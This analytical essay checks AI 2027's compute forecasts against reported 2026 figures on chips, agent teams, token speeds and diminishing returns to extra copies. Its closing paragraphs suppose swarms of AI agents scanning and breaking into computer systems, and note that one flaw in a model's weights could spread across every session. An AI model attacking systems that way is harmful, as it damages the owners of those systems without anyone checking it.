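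OpenAI is paying more for its computing power than the forecast implied. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. AI 2027 had OpenBrain spending $40 billion. OpenAI's spending, divided by its average number of chips, is $13,500 a year per H100-equivalent, compared with a forecast of $10,000. The forecast is closer on electrical power. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, and Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 by the end of 2027.

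Forecasts for individual rivals vary more. The supplement's figures imply that Elon Musk's company xAI owned about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. Dean expects xAI to own 9% of the world's chips by the end of 2027 but to use 12%, which contradicts Dean's assumption that xAI uses only the chips it owns. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company, now part of SpaceXAI, is nearing 1.44 million GPUs in operation. Even if every one were a GB300, the total would be 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 6% to 7% of the world's supply at the end of 2026.

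Readers challenged some of these inputs when the scenario came out. One doubted that revenue would triple every year to pay for the chips, since that trend seemed to rest on two data points. A defender of the forecast conceded that the trend covered only about two years, but said each year had several data points. OpenAI's spending has since exceeded the forecast. Another reader pointed out that Nvidia's Rubin chips would hardly be used for training before 2027 and that the larger Rubin Ultra would follow about a year later, so companies had a reason to pace their purchases. Dean, who had written the forecast before Nvidia announced that schedule, agreed but thought automated research would by then create urgent demand for chips anyway. Others felt that the forecast underestimated China. The reply was that Huawei's CloudMatrix systems were about half as cost-efficient as American companies'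 hardware, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much.

Model size is hard to check because the leading developers keep it secret. Dean started with an estimate of 200 billion active weights for GPT-4o and multiplied it by the square root of a thousandfold increase in training compute. That gives 6.3 trillion, so the published figure of 10 trillion is rounded up by almost 60%.

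Dean's forecast can be compared indirectly with 2026 models by the number of copies per chip. The forecast for early 2027 has 300,000 copies running on 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.9 copies per GB300-equivalent. The range inferred from Li and Bye's study for Claude Fable 5 is 0.9 to 1.8. A leading 2026 model therefore seems to need about as much hardware per copy as the model in Dean's forecast, or somewhat more. But each copy in the forecast generates 230 tokens a second, while several leading models delivered only around 35 to each user in May 2026.

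No developer publishes the share of its chips that runs AI researchers, which Dean put at 4% for 2026. Four per cent of OpenAI's $50 billion is $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. At ITPro's figure of $600 a day in tokens for each OpenAI researcher, that would cover about 9,100 researchers, nearly as many people as Epoch AI estimated for all the leading AI companies together in 2025. OpenAI was therefore probably still below 4%, unless many of its internal agents run without being charged to any one researcher. The 6% for 2027 is partly a choice, because a company that valued extra workers over extra experiments could double the number of AI workers by moving another 6% of its chips from experiments to running them.

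### Later revisions and AI 2040

The authors have since changed their dates more than their estimates of how many copies could run. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding job at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which gives new forecasts by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That score is weak evidence about the chip forecasts, because the authors no longer grade their compute predictions for late 2025.

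In the update, Kokotajlo guesses that AI already doubles the speed of coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo thinks that at a 20-fold speedup, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. If the gain over unassisted work keeps doubling every five months, companies will reach that point in about 21 months, in 2028. Lifland has generally expected later dates, and Halstead puts the chance of reaching that point by January 2030 at 60%.

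A delay would make the first such workforce larger because the leading company would have more chips by then. If its compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, a one-year delay would raise the 300,000 copies forecast for early 2027 to about a million, assuming the same speed and model size.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, a step the earlier forecasting model left out. This change also affects the forecast for the end of 2027, because it makes very fast progress less likely and Dean's quarterly path depends on such progress. In that path, the AI shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion within about six months while becoming far more capable. If it stayed at 10 trillion, memory would still allow 600,000 copies at 360 tokens a second, but they would need more arithmetic than the chips can perform.

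Dean and five co-authors also wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and their governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, two to three years later than in AI 2027. Dean's 2025 supplement projects that a shortage of silicon wafers will slow growth in computing power after 2027 to about 1.7-fold a year, including gains from faster chips. If the leading company's computing power grew at that rate, the 600,000 copies of late 2027 would become 1.7 to 2.9 million by 2030, assuming the same model running at the same speed.

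## Agent teams and speeds observed in use

AI 2027 describes a company running 200,000 AI agents as researchers by March 2027. The largest organised team in public accounts up to December 2026 seems to be a twentieth of that size, the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI used at once in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and the question is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can produce infinite speeds. The agents proved that the equations can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

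### The Navier–Stokes team

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff organised the work in stages. On September 1 they set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Each group received its own version of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others had to prove that it can break down.

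The first success came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that these equations can also break down. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. The winning group finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

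Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would work 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person working full-time for 440 years. This is an upper limit, because many of the agents joined partway through. If the Euler group started with the first agents, the move happened about 50 hours into the run. A team that had all 10,000 agents only for the remaining 38 hours would have worked about 380,000 agent-hours.

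The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That is 41 tokens a second per agent if all 10,000 ran throughout, or 95 if they ran for only 38 hours. Leading models in 2026 typically write 35 to 70 tokens a second at standard speed, so 41 is plausible if the agents rarely paused, and 95 is plausible if OpenAI ran its own project faster than standard speed. The true total is therefore probably within a factor of two or three of the ceiling.

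OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a standard price of $20 per million output tokens for that model, the company's flagship in the summer of 2026. At that price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $2.6 million, which fits the executives' figure. Input tokens would add to the total, and the unreleased model may well cost more to run.

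The team's cost and size don't show the maximum number of agents OpenAI could run. If its chips can serve 1 to 6 million frontier agents, as the hardware estimates suggest for the end of 2026, this team used between 0.2% and 1% of that capacity.

The result is also weak evidence of what 10,000 agents usually achieve. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 170 billion on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The only other solution OpenAI announced that day was for Euler, and at the same writing speeds its 100 agents would have used less than 2 billion tokens. More than half the tokens therefore went to problems for which OpenAI announced no solution that day. The Euler team worked at most 5,000 agent-hours, so agent-hours are a poor guide to the importance of a result.

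How much the agents did alone depends partly on what counts as working alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls them autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair. People chose the target, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups, but OpenAI says those ideas came from the agents' own intermediate results.

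The agents could also build on earlier human work. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy of using an outside force to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year pursuing it with Anthropic's models. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. None of this changes the number of agents or hours, but it makes it harder to estimate how many agent-hours the proof would have taken without those earlier ideas.

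### The search of DNA databases

Two weeks later, Anthropic reported a smaller team of agents that worked with much less human involvement. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

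*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports from the preprint that the search took 21.5 hours and ran without human input. The agents scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside the enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One report described an enzyme next to a long run of repeated DNA, which an agent had noticed while reading the raw sequence.

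The preprint's 949 agents are sessions, which didn't all run for the whole 21.5-hour search, so the total was less than the 20,400 agent-hours found by multiplying the two figures. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 each. If all of them had run from start to finish, each would have processed only about 3 tokens a second. At 68 tokens a second, roughly the standard speed of Anthropic's leading models, an agent could write 227,000 tokens in 56 minutes. Sessions of that length would add up to about 880 agent-hours, with an average of 41 agents running at a time.

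The real numbers were probably higher, because agents also have to wait for database searches to finish. If they spent three quarters of each session waiting, about 160 ran at once and the total was 3,500 agent-hours. But the token count may include text the agents read, which would lower the estimate. Either way, 20,400 agent-hours looks several times too high.

OpenAI used 10,000 agents, about ten times Anthropic's 949 sessions, but those agents wrote roughly 600 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as the whole DNA search used.

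People still set the agents' goal and decided which reports to follow up in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human contribution to the discovery as "only high-level direction". *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre suspects people guided the search more than that. Mestre did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen on what Mestre considers essentially the same finding. If Mestre is right, people had a larger part in choosing where to look, but the figure of 21.5 hours without human input would not change.

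Counting agents can also leave out most of the computing power they use. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which a single session worked on several targets for 48 hours and could use up to 12,500 H100-hours on specialised design software. Using all of it would take an average of about 260 chips, in addition to those that ran the model.

| Team | Agents | Duration | Agent-hours, at most | Tokens |
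|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours | 880,000 | 130 billion written |
| OpenAI, Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | 5,000 | Under 2 billion written (inferred) |
| Anthropic, DNA search | 949 sessions | 21.5 hours | 20,400 | 215.6 million |

### Agents in everyday work

Companies choose which of these projects to publicise, so routine use is a better guide to what agents normally do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of such use. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

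Two other numbers, both from *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026), are less reliable. The post gives the ratio as 3.14, which a footnote explains is a joke about pi. It also says the typical researcher runs four agents in parallel, which OpenAI's text doesn't support. OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at their busiest moment of the day, counting the subagents that their agents launch.

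Spending has risen even faster than running time. By mid-August the median researcher's use had passed $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing $14 in late March, while Willison (2026), a software developer, reads it as showing about $50 in April and $150 in June. On either reading, the last fourfold increase took less than three months.

The heaviest users account for much of the total. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If the top tenth of the staff each used at least $7,000 and the next 40% at least $600, the average was at least $940 per person a day. Dividing that by 24.8 hours gives at least $38 for each hour an agent ran. At that price, an agent costs about as much per hour as many office workers, so money as well as chips limits how many agents a company will run.

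Running time is a rough measure of work. An agent that watches a training run overnight may run for eight hours and write very little. Monitoring of this kind is one of the uses that grew between January and August. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Other large companies also use agents heavily. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, half of what OpenAI's median researcher used by August. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including input. At Epoch AI's ratio of 25 input tokens to one output token, they generated about 890,000 output tokens a second, enough for 18,000 agents writing nonstop at 50 tokens a second. Their output was about twice the record-setting Navier–Stokes team's average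 of 410,000 tokens a second, though it came from ordinary office use that nobody had organised around a single goal.

### How often an agent acts

Tokens measure how much an agent writes, but the harm or good it does depends on its actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Public data on how often agents act are scarce. The best available figures come from Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that his three-person team ran 100 Codex agents at once for 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes.

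In that month the 100 agents made 7.6 million requests to OpenAI's models. If all of them ran continuously, they worked a combined 72,000 hours, and each made about 105 requests an hour (one every 34 seconds), or about 2,500 a day. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* likewise describes autonomous agents as making thousands of calls a day.

One request can lead to several actions or none, because the model may reply with several commands at once or with plain text. The agents may also have been idle at times, so their rate while working may have been higher. Coding agents probably take about 100 actions an hour, to within a factor of two or three. At that rate, ten thousand agents would take about a million actions an hour.

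The 603 billion tokens on the bill come to 79,000 per request, nearly all of them presumably text that the agent was rereading. If 2% were output, as in the older RE-Bench tests, the model wrote about 1,600 tokens per request. At 100 tokens a second, writing them would take 16 of the 34 seconds between requests. The agent would spend the rest waiting for the model to start replying, for programs to run, or for people.

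OpenAI counted the messages that the Navier–Stokes team sent, which were presumably notes between agents. The agents sent 2.7 million while they worked on the problem, or only three to seven per agent-hour, and wrote an average of 48,000 tokens for every message sent. Each agent would have run code and looked up papers many times between messages, but OpenAI gives no total for those actions.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

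Most customers receive text at a moderate speed. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 68.2 tokens a second at standard speed in February 2026. Models released later that year were about as fast. Comparisons with the fastest service, made by OpenAI and its chip supplier, imply roughly 54 tokens a second for standard GPT-5.6 Sol and 68 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI puts human thought at 8.4 tokens a second, so these models write six to eight times as fast as a person thinks.

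Customers who pay more can use the same models at two or three times the speed. *The Sol Also Rises*, an article from the summer of 2026, puts Codex's fast mode at about 100 tokens a second and Claude Opus 4.8's at about 150.

Steinberger's bill was $1.3 million, or $18 per agent-hour, but daily.dev reports that it would have been about $300,000, or $4 per agent-hour, without fast mode. Fast mode therefore more than quadrupled the price, while perhaps roughly doubling the speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, doubling the speed should reduce throughput by only about 30%, so the price probably reflects what customers will pay for speed as well as what it costs to provide.

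Specialised chips can run models much faster. The American company Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, which puts far more memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In February OpenAI used these chips to serve GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,000 tokens a second, though Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* notes that Spark is a smaller model. Six months later the same chips could serve a flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says the faster service doesn't reduce quality, and Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026) adds that only a select group of customers had access at first.

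Some small models reach similar speeds. In its summer 2026 rankings, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second and HyperNova 60B at 436. Neither ranked among the most capable models.

| Service | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (inferred) | 54 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5, standard (inferred) | 68 | 8 |
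| Codex, fast mode | About 100 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | 18 |
| HyperNova 60B | 436 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 89 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 112 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | Over 119 |

In October OpenAI also began to offer very high speeds on ordinary hardware, with GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports speeds of up to eight times Astra's standard speed. If standard Astra is about as fast as standard Sol, its top speed is roughly 430 tokens a second. Epoch AI's fitted delay of 5 milliseconds per step would allow only 200 steps a second, so OpenAI must have shortened the delay, produced more than one token per step through speculative decoding, or both.

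This result matters more for a developer's own agents than the Cerebras result, because Blackwell chips make up a large part of the existing supply, so a developer could speed up some of its agents without waiting for special hardware. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has each copy writing 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 430 at the end of that year, so the fastest services of 2026 are already faster than the forecast. But Dean expects hundreds of thousands of copies to run that fast at once. The estimates of millions of agents on today's chips assume much slower service, and multiplying them by 430 or 750 tokens a second would greatly overstate what the hardware can produce.

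## Why more or faster copies do not give proportionally more work

A company that doubles the tokens its agents produce rarely gets twice as much finished work. Extra copies repeat one another's work and make the same mistakes, while faster copies spend a growing share of their time waiting. A developer can run fewer copies at higher speed on the same chips, so the best use of those chips depends on which loss is larger.

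### What extra copies add

When ten copies look for the cause of the same bug, the first to find it makes most of the others' work redundant. This is especially likely with copies of one model, because they tend to try similar ideas first when given the same task. An operator can reduce the overlap by giving them different assignments, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. But some assignments lead nowhere, as happened with the attempts to prove that the flow always stays smooth.

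Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million, so a large team has to split into groups that exchange only selected findings. Each note an agent reads also takes computation and lengthens the record the agent keeps for the rest of its session.

Identical copies share blind spots too. Suppose *n* copies each judge whether a proof is sound, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Averaging their judgements is then worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

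$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If *r* is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges. Ten thousand copies are worth ten, and adding more barely helps.

Repeated attempts at a task add less when they fail for the same reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once on 88% of such tasks. If the model can't do the other 65% at all, five attempts would still complete only 35%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

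Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, so copies of a model may be unreliable judges of one another's work. One mistake can also spread through many results. In October OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

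A well-organised group can still do things that no single copy could. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that general AI may arrive as a society of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. This is compatible with diminishing returns, because the ten-thousandth agent can add far less than the tenth even if the whole team solves a problem that ten agents never would.

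### Putting a number on the loss

Economists often represent these losses with a single exponent *p*, smaller than 1:

$$\text{effective labour} = N^{p}$$

| *p* | 300,000 copies count as | Doubling the copies multiplies labour by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 6,800 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 85,000 | 1.9 |

The middle column compares the workforce with one copy working alone, which requires the strong assumption that the exponent stays the same from the second copy to the 300,000th. Comparing two large workforces is safer because the exponent has to hold only over the range between them. Going from 10,000 copies to 300,000 raises effective labour 5.5-fold if *p* is 0.5, and almost 11-fold if it is 0.7, the value in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model.

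Evidence for any particular value is thin, and the standard formula for technological progress helps explain why. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological change, uses a version of it in which λ plays the role of *p*:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A*. On the right, *S* is total research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When technology grows at a steady rate, the right side must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Decades of steady growth therefore reveal only the ratio of λ to β. For example, an exponent λ of 0.5 with a β of 1 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. Estimating λ and β separately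 requires a sudden jump in research effort.

The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from the 3.1 that OpenAI reported for August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* responded to the August figure by pointing out that OpenAI hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time gives 3.1 times the scientific output.

A survey of 101 people, also part of OpenAI's October figures, gives a rough idea of how much agents increase output. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7. The combined running time of people and agents had risen much more, by a factor of 6.7.

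METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

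A 1.7-fold gain from 6.7 times as much labour implies an exponent of 0.27, and a 1.9-fold gain implies 0.34. Both exponents are probably too low, because they treat an hour of agent time as equal to an hour of a researcher's time. If an agent-hour is worth 0.3 of a researcher's hour, total labour rose only 2.7-fold, and a 1.9-fold gain implies an exponent of 0.64. The calculation using the 1.9-fold gain also combines one company's labour with another's progress. Exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 seem defensible, so the effective size of a 300,000-copy workforce is uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

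### What extra speed adds

Speeding up a copy avoids duplication and coordination, but it shortens only the part of a job that the model spends generating text. Computer scientists calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law. If a share *w* of the original time goes on waiting, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Suppose an agent spends 30% of its time waiting for programs, experiments or people, and the rest generating text. If it generates text 20 times faster, the whole job goes only about 3 times faster, since 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/20) ≈ 3. The agent then spends about 90% of its time waiting. Even infinitely fast text generation would make the job only about 3.3 times faster.

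The 30% may be optimistic for coding agents that already write quickly. Steinberger's 100 agents each sent a request every 34 seconds and spent perhaps 16 of those seconds writing. If the other 18 seconds stayed the same, raising the writing speed 7.5 times, from 100 tokens a second to 750, would cut the cycle to about 20 seconds, and each agent would do only 1.7 times as much work.

AI 2027 claims that in September 2027 each copy does about a year of human work every week. All the waiting involved in that year's work would then have to fit into the same week. A single experiment that takes seven days to run would leave no time for anything else, unless the copy could do the rest of the work while it ran.

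Developers can reduce the waiting by splitting a slow set of software tests across many machines, or by letting an agent start a second task while the first one runs. Agents also reduce the time spent waiting for help from people. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer questions to an internal support channel, and that one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because coding agents handle much of that work. Physical processes and large training runs are much harder to shorten.

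Dean's three settings for 1,000 inference chips show that one loss favors fewer, faster copies and the other favors more, slower ones. The table lists speed times the square root of the number of copies, which assumes an exponent of 0.5, scaled so that the result for the slowest copies is 1. The last column also applies Amdahl's law, assuming the slowest copies spend 30% of their time waiting.

| Setting | Copies | Tokens a second each | Effective labour, no waiting | Effective labour, 30% waiting |
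|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Without waiting, the middle setting does twice as much work as the slow one, even though it produces slightly fewer tokens. This advantage disappears once waiting is included. The last column somewhat understates how much work the fast settings can do, because chips can serve other copies while one waits. Still, it suggests that a developer should use the faster settings mainly for work that involves little besides thinking.

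### Reliability and the need for people

Agents that need human help also have to wait for it. At OpenAI, people stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to summer 2026. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain cases.

Between March and October, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 13% to 35%, and for two-to-four-hour tasks it rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success varies a great deal by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

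People are also still closely involved at other companies. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. In Epoch AI's November test of six models, which used tasks drawn from its own work, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Work that scores 82% can save an employee a lot of time, but the employee still has to find and fix what falls short.

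This checking could require a large staff. Running nonstop, 300,000 agents complete 900,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If a person spent only 15 minutes checking each shift, the company would need about 28,000 people on duty every day, nearly three times the number that Epoch AI estimated for all the leading AI companies in 2025. To use this many agents, the company would have to let most of them work unchecked or have other agents check them, and copies of the same model might miss the same faults.

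### Do experiments need too much computing power?

Even perfectly reliable automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In Dean's forecast, experiments get 35% of the leading company's computing power and training runs get 20%. If the 20% is enough for one training run, the 35% is enough for fewer than two experiments of the same size, or 175 experiments a hundredth of the size. AI 2027 describes 300,000 copies running in September 2027, so 175 experiments would be about one for every 1,700 copies. If each experiment were a ten-thousandth of the size of the training run, there would be about one for every 17 copies.

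Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, extra research labour is useless without extra computing power. When σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. The table holds computing power fixed and assumes that both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
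|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power, for research at leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up its own development on a limited supply of chips. The alternative model accounts for experiments at the scale of the leading models, which need more computing power with each generation. In that model σ is about 0, so extra researchers add almost nothing without more computing power. The data on research computing and wages are limited, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials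 to settle the question.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways in which better AI speeds up research. It can get more AI labour from the same chips, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. Because the tasks complement one another, extra copies add less and less while people still have to do some of the work. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, a limitation stated in the paper, so it is not evidence that experiments won't be the bottleneck.

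In a calculation about industrial growth, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment at a σ of 1. In American data, 70% of research spending goes to labour. With that share, ten times as much cognitive labour raises research effort fivefold, before any loss from duplication. The share is probably much lower in AI research, which spends heavily on computing.

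The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Small experiments have worked well for some questions. For example, DeepMind derived the Chinchilla rule mainly from models much smaller than the one it then trained to test it. But some techniques improve small models and fail at full size, and researchers may discover this only by training the large model.

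Automated researchers might also get more out of the same chips. One copy can run an experiment and share the result with all the others, so they don't have to repeat it. Copies can think longer about which test would be most informative, look for bugs before it starts, and stop it early if it goes wrong. Agents are already fairly good at the last of these, and Udinmwen reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. Copies can also work on problems that need few outside steps, such as mathematical proofs.

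OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers can switch projects quickly. After the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Chips can therefore move between projects, but these figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

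Good experiments also depend on good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as useful as one from a recent human-written paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The comparison covers only one technique, but it suggests that agents' judgement may limit them before computing power does. OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

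Observed progress hasn't settled the debate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. METR's estimated 1.9-fold gain would be close to the ceiling of 2 if σ were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight, so the estimate, if correct, is some evidence against a very low σ. But a tenfold speedup would strain the chip supply far more than a twofold one.

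Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of the company's AI research had been automated, but it found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't strictly conflict, because AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without having sped it up much yet.

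### Work that divides easily

These limits are much weaker for some activities than for research. Ten thousand agents can each scan a different set of computer systems for the same flaw without communicating, so the exponent for such work is close to 1 until they run out of systems to scan. Sending messages is just as easy to divide among agents, although the recipients can read only so many. Editing code falls between these activities and research. Agents working on separate programs rarely interfere with one another, but thousands of agents changing one program would create conflicting edits and have to wait for the same tests.

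In Anthropic's search for new enzymes, agents could score most of the protein families independently, so more copies would have finished the scoring sooner. But more copies would not have shortened the scientists' laboratory experiments.

Low reliability also limits damage less than it limits research. An agent that breaks into a third of the systems it attacks does real harm without anyone checking its work, whereas research that is right a third of the time is of little use until someone has checked it. The similarity that makes 10,000 copies poor at checking a proof can also make faults widespread, since a flaw in the weights may affect every session that meets the same conditions.

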